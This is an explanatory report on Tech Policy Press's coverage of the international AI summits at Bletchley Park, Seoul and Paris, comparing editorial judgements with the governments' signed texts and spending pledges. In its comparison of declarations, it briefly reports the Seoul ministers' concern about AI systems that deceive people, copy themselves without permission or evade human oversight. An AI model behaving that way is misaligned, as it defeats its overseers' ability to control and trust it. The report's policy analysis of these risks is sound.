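# Tech Policy Press on the International AI Summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

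## What is Tech Policy Press, and what were the three summits?

Tech Policy Press is an American nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. Between November 2023 and February 2025 it covered the first three international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), which governments held at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Its coverage consisted of staff reports, editor Justin Hendrix's podcast, and essays by outside contributors.

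### The publication and its editor

Hendrix founded the publication with Bryan Jones, who now chairs its board. *Justin Hendrix*, a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, dates the founding to 2020. Protego Press, the legal entity behind the publication, dates back to 2019, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces American charities' tax filings. Tech Policy Press says its founders provided most of the initial funding, with small donations from individuals.

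Tech Policy Press received grants from the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network in 2022, and from Reset.tech, an initiative on technology and democracy, in 2023. By 2024 the MacArthur and Ford foundations were also funding it. In 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, it took in about $500,000, all from contributions, and had three employees at the end of the year. In 2024 its income rose to $1.4 million and it spent $838,500, according to Impala's *PROTEGO PRESS*, a profile in a database of nonprofits. It published more than 500 articles and podcasts in 2023, which three people could hardly have produced alone, so outside writers did much of the work.

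The publication's stated aim is to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and it does not claim to be neutral about its subject. The editors name six areas of concern: concentrated power, the economy and labour, ethics (chiefly privacy, surveillance and personal freedom), geopolitics, racism and other forms of oppression, and elections. The danger that AI might cause a catastrophe is not among the six, though a writer could raise it under several of them. A list of headings is limited evidence, but it suggests which questions the editors were most likely to bring to a summit on AI safety.

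Hendrix spent more than a decade on the business side of The Economist. According to a profile by the NYU Game Center, he ran brand marketing and the events business in the Americas, and later, as a vice president, directed the development of new digital media products. He then led NYC Media Lab, which SXSW's conference biography *Justin Hendrix* describes as a partnership between New York City's industry and its universities. He developed a course called "Tech, Media & Democracy" with faculty at five universities, and according to Digital Content Next, this course settled what he wanted to do next. He is now chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press and teaches at New York University.

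### Whose view a piece carries

Tech Policy Press distinguishes two kinds of submission in its contributor guidelines. An "analysis" uses evidence to explain a policy debate, a law or a piece of research. A "perspective" argues for what should or should not happen. Contributors send finished drafts, typically of 800 to 1,500 words, and are not paid. They must disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject. The staff edit for accuracy, clarity, style and length, and they alone decide what to publish.

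Under Tech Policy Press' policy on opinions, a signed piece gives its author's opinion, which the organisation, its directors and its editors may not share. Editors who choose an essay think its argument deserves readers, but they don't necessarily agree with it, and an editor who wants a debate will print essays that contradict each other. Even Hendrix's own author page, Tech Policy Press' *Justin Hendrix*, carries a note that the opinions are his. So when a contributor calls a summit a failure, that is the contributor's view, and it would be a mistake to report that Tech Policy Press condemned the summit.

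Tech Policy Press states that it keeps full authority over what it publishes, and acknowledges that it occasionally runs pieces by people whose employers share its funders. This is relevant to essays from civil society (campaign groups, unions, charities and academics), because many such groups also rely on foundation grants. Readers may reasonably want to know about shared funding, though it does not refute an argument.

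Fellows, who rank somewhere between staff and contributors, are journalists, researchers and advocates from several countries who write for the publication part-time with regular guidance from its editors. The programme began in August 2023 with seven places and funding from Reset, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2024*. Less than four weeks before the Paris summit, Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer (2025) introduced a second group of nine, chosen from close to 700 applicants, in *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*. Fellows write both news and opinion, so readers can't tell which they are reading from the title "fellow" alone.

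The podcast episode *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (Hendrix, 2025) combines speeches by the French president, the Indian prime minister and the US vice president with remarks from a policy conference in Washington and Hendrix's own narration. A sentence from the episode may therefore be Hendrix's judgement or a politician's claim that he included to question it.

### The vocabulary of the summits

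"AI safety" means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some people use the term for all such harms, including bias in a program that screens job applicants. Others use it mainly for catastrophes and systems that escape human control. The British government used the broad sense at Bletchley when it said its new testing body would work on problems ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

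"Existential risk" is a narrower term for the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An engineered epidemic could kill millions, which would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity could recover. In their declaration, the governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not use the word "existential".

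"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category without changing if developers build better ones. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also included narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if they had comparably harmful capabilities. The companies that made promises at Seoul six months later left narrow systems out of their definition.

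An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Without specialists of its own, a government must take a developer's word for what a model can do. Britain launched the first institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced another. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs by the end of the Seoul summit, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit.

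### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Hosts | United Kingdom | South Korea and the United Kingdom | France, with India as co-chair |
| Format | About 150 people, in person | Leaders online, ministers in person | More than 1,000 people, in person |
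| Main texts | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

The British government invited ministers and heads of government to Bletchley Park, along with AI companies, academics and some civil society groups, and its choice of guests drew criticism. The figure of 150 comes from the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China attended and signed the declaration. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies to manage them, though each country could do so in its own way. They also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

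On the second day, a smaller group made a more concrete promise. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU met leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. China was not in this group. Participants at the summit also raised stronger measures, such as making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding and requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, but left those for later meetings.

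The Seoul summit was smaller by design, and Allen and Adamson call it a "mini summit". On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session for leaders. Ministers met in Seoul on the second. In their declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. In an annex, they said they intended to link their safety institutes in an international network. Ten countries and the EU signed, the same group that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. China took part in person that day, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* notes, but did not sign.

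### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made on 21 May 2024, are the most detailed promise to come out of the three summits. The companies included most of the big American developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted two of the others, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The British government had added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

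Each company promised to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text of the commitments in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out what a framework must contain. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

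Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could significantly help a small group make a biological weapon, one of the dangers the ministers named at Seoul. The developer would test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the developer might train the model to refuse such requests and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. The developer would then judge whether the remaining risk was below the threshold. If it wasn't, the developer would withhold the model or stop building it.

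The company makes the judgment at each step. It chooses the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and goes ahead with development if it assesses the remaining risk as low enough. It must tell the public how it carries out the commitments, but may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check its work. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

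The commitments are voluntary. No law enforces them, and they contain no penalty for companies that break them. Bengio welcomed them in the British government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The commitments did have some effect. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli reports that many of the companies had met them by the Paris summit, although none presented its framework there.

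### The Paris summit

France opened the third summit to far more people. Caroli reports more than 1,000 attendees from over 100 countries, and around 100 side events over about ten days. Heads of government, company chiefs, academics, campaigners and artists came to the Grand Palais. The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. "Public interest AI" means AI built or governed to serve public needs before private profit.

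The closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It records that a group of founding members launched a platform and "incubator" for public interest AI, to support existing projects and narrow the gap between countries with and without access to the technology. The participants welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The signatories noted the earlier voluntary commitments, but the statement contains no new safety promise from companies comparable to the one at Seoul.

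Counts of the signatories differ. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Caroli counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and Hendrix said on his podcast that there were more than 70 nations. The list of names is the safest guide, though some governments may have signed after Canada published it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

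## What did it publish on Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Tech Policy Press published little about the first two summits at the time. Its clearest piece on Bletchley is a staff writer's guide to a busy week in AI policy, which covers the summit last. It has no comparable piece on Seoul under that summit's name.

Tech Policy Press provides search engines with a list of its page addresses, and none from July 2023 to August 2024 contains the word "Bletchley" or "Seoul". An article can still discuss a summit without naming it in its address, as the Bletchley guide does. From their titles, two articles from November 2023, on the "siren song" of AI safety and on inequality in global AI governance, may well touch on Bletchley. But the editors did publish articles on other international efforts in those months, including a UN advisory body's interim report, the case for an AI treaty and a global summit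 on deepfake abuse. They also published at least two articles on President Biden's executive order and kept a running tracker of the US Senate's AI forums.

### Miller's guide to the week

Gabby Miller, then a staff writer, published *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. She began with the executive order, a set of instructions to federal agencies that Biden had signed the previous day, and gave it by far the most space. Much of the order, she wrote, concerned national security. It required developers to share safety test results for new models that might threaten that security, but it also covered privacy, workers and discrimination. Among the reactions she quoted, Senator Charles Schumer congratulated Biden and said Congress now had to legislate. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology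 (CDT), an American advocacy group, praised the order for addressing areas that already used AI, such as housing, education and public benefits.

Miller then turned to the G7, whose leaders had issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on the same day. She also described the Senate's "Insight Forums", closed-door meetings that Schumer led. One would bring company executives and union leaders together to discuss work, and another would cover "high impact" uses in fields such as finance and health. She expected the invitation to the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to "raise eyebrows".

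Miller described Bletchley as a meeting about frontier systems and "the future risks they pose", and wrote mostly about who would attend. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, was going, as were Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and Giorgia Meloni of Italy. Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau were not going. Rishi Sunak had faced a backlash for inviting China, and it was unclear whether the Chinese technology minister would come. In a separate entry, she reported that a British government taskforce would give ten-minute demonstrations at the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

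Much of the Bletchley entry is about American policy. Miller listed what Harris announced on 1 November, the summit's first day, including a US AI safety institute, draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, and more than $200 million from ten foundations. The article has an earlier date, so Miller or an editor must have added this later. Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* names the ten foundations. Three of them, Omidyar, Ford and MacArthur, funded Tech Policy Press at some point between 2022 and 2024. The guide does not mention this connection, though it mentions the foundations only in passing.

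Miller doubted that the week's activity would add up to "effective global governance", and noted that the EU's AI Act was the only substantial legislation close to becoming law. Her ranking suits a US-based publication, and others saw the week similarly. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the AI risk debate forum LessWrong, reports that many people thought Biden's order "somewhat overshadowed" Bletchley. But a reader who relied on the guide would have missed the argument in Britain at the time about whom the summit was for.

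### The dispute over Bletchley

Before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The British groups Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union federations representing hundreds of millions of workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. They objected that the summit focused on speculation about remote "existential risks", and that it invited large technology companies but left out the people AI already affected. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled by identity or postcode.

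Sunak had set out his reasons in a speech on 26 October. He said people need not lose sleep over existential risk for now, but that governments should study it because the consequences would be so serious. He would not rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that governments did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead build up its own ability to test models, and had already put £100 million into the taskforce.

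Twelve organisations and individuals who had attended the summit answered that argument in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated 1 November. They asked governments to regulate the full range of AI risks, starting with those already affecting the public. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones that required independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, established legal liability when things went wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms, and said regulation had made aircraft and medicines safer without stopping innovation. They also argued that institutions built to handle today's problems would lay the groundwork for handling later ones.

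Sunak and the signatories were partly talking about different systems. His point has some force for a model that no one has built yet, but very little for software that already screens benefit claims. They disagreed less about testing than their language suggests. Both supported it, but the signatories wanted it required by law and done by testers independent of industry, while the summit produced a voluntary plan between governments and companies. CDT's chief executive had welcomed Biden's order that week for attending to the harms that CDT and the other signatories thought the summit had pushed aside.

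The letter's complaint about the guest list is stronger than its complaint about the subject. Even the civil society groups that attended wrote that the organisers had invited only "a small subset" of those working on AI, and that regions outside the rich world needed more of a voice. The complaint about the subject needs some qualification. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), from one of the letter's organisers, noted that the declaration opened with existing uses and harms before it turned to frontier AI. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, published the harsher charge that the summit's idea of safety ignored present harms and looked "hundreds of years" ahead, but that is hard to reconcile with a plan to test the next generation of models.

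Campaigners were not the only critics. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, regretted that Britain had made existential risk a key focus and put unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control at the top of the agenda. *On the UK Summit*, published on LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint, that the declaration "neglected existential risk", though its author still thought the summit well worth having. The two complaints are compatible because the think tank was judging the agenda and the invitations, while the LessWrong author was judging the text that governments signed, which leaves out the word "existential".

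The summit's defenders replied that it had got the United States and China to sign the same declaration. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* said China's signature established "a common language with which to discuss shared interests", but doubted that Britain could remain an independent broker for long given its closeness to the United States. Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, thought the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". A guest writer in UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) defended the focus on frontier AI, arguing that governments should take the warnings of industry leaders and AI scientists at their word. In Time's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), Billy Perrigo concluded that the summit had made "limited, but meaningful, progress".

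China's signature was a real diplomatic result, but it does not answer the campaigners' objection to the summit's focus. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary hosted by the University of Southampton, suggests that 27 countries may find it easier to agree on vague, long-term risks than on election disinformation or copyright, where governments and companies have interests to defend now. If so, the focus the campaigners disliked helped make the agreement possible. The commentary recommended that the Korean and French hosts make room at the next two summits for harms that were already affecting people.

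### Hendrix on "AI countergovernance"

Three months after Bletchley, Hendrix devoted a podcast episode to a similar complaint, though neither he nor his guest mentioned the summits. In *Imagining AI Countergovernance* (2024), he interviewed Blair Attard-Frost, a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto who had published an essay on the idea in December 2023. "AI countergovernance" means communities or workers resisting AI systems that do not serve them and trying to change how the organisations behind those systems make decisions. Scholars first used "countergovernance" for one state's response to another state's decisions, and later for citizens' opposition to their own government's plans. Attard-Frost contrasted AI countergovernance, which is aimed primarily at the organisation rather than the technology, with participatory AI, in which the people a system affects help to design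 it.

Attard-Frost discussed three cases:

- **Project Maven.** In 2018 Google employees protested against a contract with the Pentagon for what Attard-Frost recalled as drone surveillance. Many signed a letter, some resigned, and Google gave up the contract. It has since taken on other military work.
- **Sidewalk Toronto.** Residents fought a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, for a "smart" district on Toronto's old industrial land. They held town hall meetings and drew up alternative plans. The company withdrew in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, but many observers thought the opposition had mattered too.
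- **The Hollywood strikes.** In 2023 writers and actors struck partly over the use of their work to train generative AI, and over the prospect of studios replacing them with it. Attard-Frost said that the writers had won some of their demands but could not recall the exact terms.

The cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Google later returned to military work, and the pandemic alone may have ended the Toronto project. In each case, the opponents also had leverage over the company, through their labour or a dispute about public land. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm has no such leverage, which is a reason to want the enforceable laws that the Bletchley communiqué called for.

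Attard-Frost proposed four steps for people who want to try it. A community first discusses what it wants from AI and what it fears, then investigates the system and the laws that apply, builds awareness by sharing what it has learned, and opposes the system if it still objects. Hendrix asked how much opponents need to understand about the technology, and whether activists could fairly use AI against the companies that make it. Attard-Frost replied that people building a system need detailed technical knowledge, while people fighting police facial recognition mostly need to know what the police intend to do with it. Attard-Frost added that activists who want to use AI themselves should first go through the same discussion and investigation.

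The closest link to Bletchley is Attard-Frost's view of the frontier. Attard-Frost sees loss of control over a future superintelligence as a larger version of existing problems, such as systems no one can explain and people who trust machines too readily. Governments should therefore solve those problems now, on this view, using evidence from the present, and better outcomes should follow. The communiqué's signatories had argued much the same. The argument works where a future danger is a larger version of a present one, but it helps less with a danger that has no present counterpart, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. Hendrix did not raise that objection, and he showed sympathy for Attard-Frost's views by saying that the description of AI executives as "priests" of a religion "feels very right to me".

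### Seoul, and whether the change began there

The Seoul summit in May 2024 attracted less attention overall than the one at Bletchley Park. On the eve of the meeting, a guest writer in UKTN's *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024) expected "a notably more muted affair". Tech Policy Press had plenty of other AI news to cover that month, including a policy roadmap from a group of US senators and Colorado's new AI law. It published an article on the AI safety community and its uncertain impact around the time of the summit, and a roundup of the month's global digital policy, but neither title mentions Seoul.

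Mark MacCarthy, one of its contributors, wrote in 2025 that the Seoul summit had kept to safety and excluded almost every other concern. His account contradicts the official agenda. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists the hosts' three priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity, the last meaning a fair sharing of AI's benefits. The hosts also dropped "safety" from the summit's name, although UKTN still captioned its photograph "Seoul AI Safety Summit".

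The results support MacCarthy much better. The UK government's event page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, highlights further work on severe risks, the network of safety institutes, the companies' safety commitments and a San Francisco office for Britain's own institute. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* singles out two major outcomes, the network and the commitments, both of which concern safety. The scope of safety work did widen somewhat. *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, from the British industry association techUK, describes an initiative to extend it to the systems and infrastructure around AI, because of their possible effects on society. Other subjects remained marginal. Geoffrey Cain, a writer on Chinese surveillance, told The Washington Times (2024) that voluntary company pledges would not settle whether democracies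 or authoritarian governments controlled the most advanced AI.

The move towards innovation began at Seoul only in a limited sense. The hosts added innovation to the titles of the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement, alongside safety. But Sunak had already promised before Bletchley that Britain would have a "presumption" to encourage innovation, and the most concrete promises that governments and companies made at Seoul were still about testing models and limiting severe risks.

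## What change did it see at Paris, and do the documents bear it out?

In February 2025 three writers for Tech Policy Press described a turn from safety towards innovation and economic competition. One wrote before the Paris summit, one during it and one after. Catastrophic risk did drop out of the joint statements that governments signed, but the evidence for a turn to competition comes mostly from speeches and investment announcements.

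### The new name and the French agenda

Five days before the summit opened, Hugo Neuillé wrote in *From Safety To Action* (2025) that the change of name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" signaled "a growth-oriented agenda". His best evidence is an interview with Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, who said that safety has "a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back, and that after two summits the hosts wanted to show they were "not just meeting to meet". Only the first reason concerns the summit's subject. The second is about producing results, and the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul would also have been results if the companies had presented them.

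Safety was still on the agenda as part of "trust in AI", one of the five themes, but Neuillé observed that it was no longer "the central pillar". He thought two of the other themes, "public interest AI" and "innovation and culture", could make room for governments and companies outside the United States and China.

France had industrial reasons to want that. It hoped to build up Mistral AI, a French developer then worth more than $6 billion, whose open-source models offered an alternative to OpenAI's. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy had tried to loosen the law, arguing that it could kill companies like Mistral. France eventually voted for the act after pushing for amendments. But Mistral needed American chips and capital, so France had to stay on good terms with Washington while presenting itself as Europe's spokesman. As evidence on the other side,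 Neuillé noted that France had issued a joint declaration with China on AI risks in May 2024 and announced its own equivalent of a safety institute on 3 February 2025.

Neuillé made some mistakes about the earlier summits. He wrote that France announced its ambition to host right after Seoul, but the British technology minister had already named France as a future host when the Bletchley summit opened, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). He also referred to China's "absence" from Seoul, although the UK government recorded Chinese officials among the participants. And he listed existential risks among the subjects of the Bletchley Declaration, which does not contain the word "existential".

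The first mistake matters most, because it makes the French plan look more recent than it was. The leaders at Seoul had already used the name "AI Action Summit" in their declaration of May 2024. Two months later, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control, which he thought was at least partly to oppose the American and British approach. So the agenda began to change well before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

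### Rival speeches in Paris

Mark Scott reported from the summit for Tech Policy Press on 11 February. He compared the speeches of JD Vance, the US vice president, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In his account, they disagreed about regulation but both aimed to win at home through spending.

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, the Associated Press reported in The Journal. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The law firm Mintz lists his four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): American AI should be the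 world's standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, developers should keep ideological bias out of AI, and workers should benefit from its growth.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies that already dominate the field and paralyse a promising technology. He said small firms faced endless legal costs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that some had blocked European users as a result. He also accused the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, of forcing companies to police "so-called misinformation". The point about small firms has some force, since a large company can spread its legal costs over far more customers. But it supports lighter duties on small firms and doesn't apply to the safety commitments that most of the big American developers made at Seoul.

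Von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left the room. She stressed that AI needs people's confidence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). She defended the AI Act as one set of rules in place of 27 national ones, but promised to cut red tape and announced new public money. President Emmanuel Macron went further, saying Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Scott quoted him in a companion analysis, DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), and called competition the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide.

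Scott's comparison fits Europe better than the United States. Von der Leyen announced a sum, while none of Vance's four priorities is about public spending, and his main offer to companies was lighter regulation. But other observers agreed with Scott that the tone had changed. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying "the biggest risk could be missing out". Rob Reich of Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, saw a move to "AI opportunity and national self-interest". He attributed it to French ambition, the open-source movement and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and did not list the new American administration as a cause.

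### How Hendrix built his account

In the written introduction to his podcast episode, released on 16 February, Hendrix concluded that nations were moving "decisively toward innovation and exploitation" of AI and away from restricting it. He was more cautious in the narration, where he said that the framing of the discussions "seems to indicate" such a shift and credited the observation to contributors who had written before the summit. To that extent, the episode repeats the judgement of essays like Neuillé's and is not a separate finding.

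Hendrix also spoke of a "supposed tension between regulation and innovation". He did not explain "supposed", but some of his clips give grounds for it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, defended the EU's digital laws but admitted that European start-ups complained of too much bureaucracy. Von der Leyen said the AI Act helped business by sparing companies 27 separate sets of rules, which a single law can plainly do. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technologies, said later in the episode that companies had repeatedly withheld AI products from Europe because of its rules. If he was right, the tension is real in at least some cases.

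The episode opens with a newsreel about the Paris Exhibition of 1937, then features Macron, Narendra Modi of India, Virkkunen, von der Leyen and Vance. The second half moves to State of the Net, an annual policy conference in Washington, which Hendrix attended hours after the speeches in Paris ended. Representative Jay Obernolte argued that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. Senator Edward Markey warned about technology companies' closeness to the Trump administration.

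The conference panel was mostly about law. Olivia Zhu, a former Biden official, recalled that some of the engineers she had earlier managed at large technology companies worked almost full-time on GDPR compliance. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended state laws on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. He thought it was "up in the air" whether other countries would follow Washington or leave it isolated.

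All five speakers from the summit stage were politicians, and every speaker from the conference was American. The only other speaker from Paris was Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, in a Sky News clip. She said the public should demand open and democratically governed systems instead of trusting companies' rhetoric. Hendrix included no trade unionist, no Chinese or African speaker, and no British official to explain why the UK had refused to sign. He also included no researcher on catastrophic risk, although Laura Caroli of CSIS described Yoshua Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events.

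Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the research institute AI Now, were in Paris as delegates. They warned in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that a global AI arms race was about to "eclipse" the public interest vision that the summit was meant to promote. They would have agreed with Hendrix about what was happening, but they objected to it. His selection is a reasonable sample of what leaders said, and his conclusion was about nations. The selection is less representative of the summit as a whole, because the people still working on safety were mostly at the side events.

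### What the governments signed

The signed texts are a better test than the speeches because dozens of governments had to accept the wording. The table compares the texts on four subjects. The Seoul column draws on both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
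| Human control | "unintended issues of control" | AI able to "evade human oversight" | Not mentioned |
| Innovation | "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | One of three "interrelated goals" | "Making innovation in AI thrive" |
| Competition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "avoiding market concentration" |

The first two rows support Neuillé, Scott and Hendrix. In the statement on the Australian government's website, the ministers at Seoul described systems that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The nearest equivalent in the Paris text is a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity".

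The Paris statement also contains no thresholds for severe risk and does not mention the plan made at Seoul to identify them. The ministers at Seoul intended to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. This omission is stronger evidence of a change than the new name.

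But Caroli goes too far in writing that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists "safe" among the qualities AI should have. The signatories also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, though they did not describe how a powerful model might cause a disaster.

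The third row shows more continuity than Scott suggested when he wrote that AI policy had until recently focused "almost exclusively" on safety. The governments at Bletchley had already endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation in the UK government's published text. The ministers at Seoul wrote a section on innovation that supported the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. Innovation was one of six priorities at Paris, alongside access to AI, trustworthiness, work, sustainability and international cooperation, and this list does not read like a programme for an economic race.

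The Paris signatories wanted to stop a few companies from dominating the market, but they wrote nothing about competition between countries. Governments would be unlikely to announce in a joint statement that they meant to beat each other, so this omission is weak evidence against Scott, and their budgets are more informative.

### The money

France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI over the next few years. More than 60 European companies and investors pledged another €150 billion, and the Commission added €50 billion, for a European total of €200 billion. A nonprofit fund called Current AI came out of the public interest theme. It started with €400 million in pledges and a five-year goal of €2.5 billion, according to RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025).

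The European total was 500 times what donors had pledged to Current AI. The ratio exaggerates the difference in political interest, because computing infrastructure costs far more than grants to public projects. All of these figures are also promises, and the French and European totals may overlap. Even so, they are the best evidence that competition had become a leading aim. RAND adds that France, Germany and Italy had been raising unprecedented sums over the previous year, while the headlines were about the AI Act. They had therefore begun this policy before they displayed it at Paris.

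### Who signed and who refused

The best count of the Paris signatories is the 63 given in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS's total of 61 matches the number of countries alone, and Hendrix's "more than 70" is too high. The Canadian list is shorter, probably because some countries signed late. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters on 11 February that the French presidency had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

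The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing. Caroli reports that it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said only that Britain signed what was in its "national interest". Another British explanation, given to the Financial Times, was that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

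Britain objected partly because the text had too little about danger, while the United States reportedly objected over inclusion and international governance. The two refusals therefore should not be read as a joint vote against safety. China signed, which the Los Angeles Times called "a surprise move", although China had also signed at Bletchley.

### New Delhi, a year later

The direction taken at Paris seems to have continued at the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concluded that the agenda had moved from "AI safety" towards the spread and use of AI and its effects on development. The Indian government gave the summit three "sutras", or principles: people, planet and progress. Its seven working groups, or "chakras", dealt with skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources,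 and economic growth.

The governments' declaration at New Delhi moved further from Bletchley than their Paris declaration had. The text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". A short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" endorses technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry.

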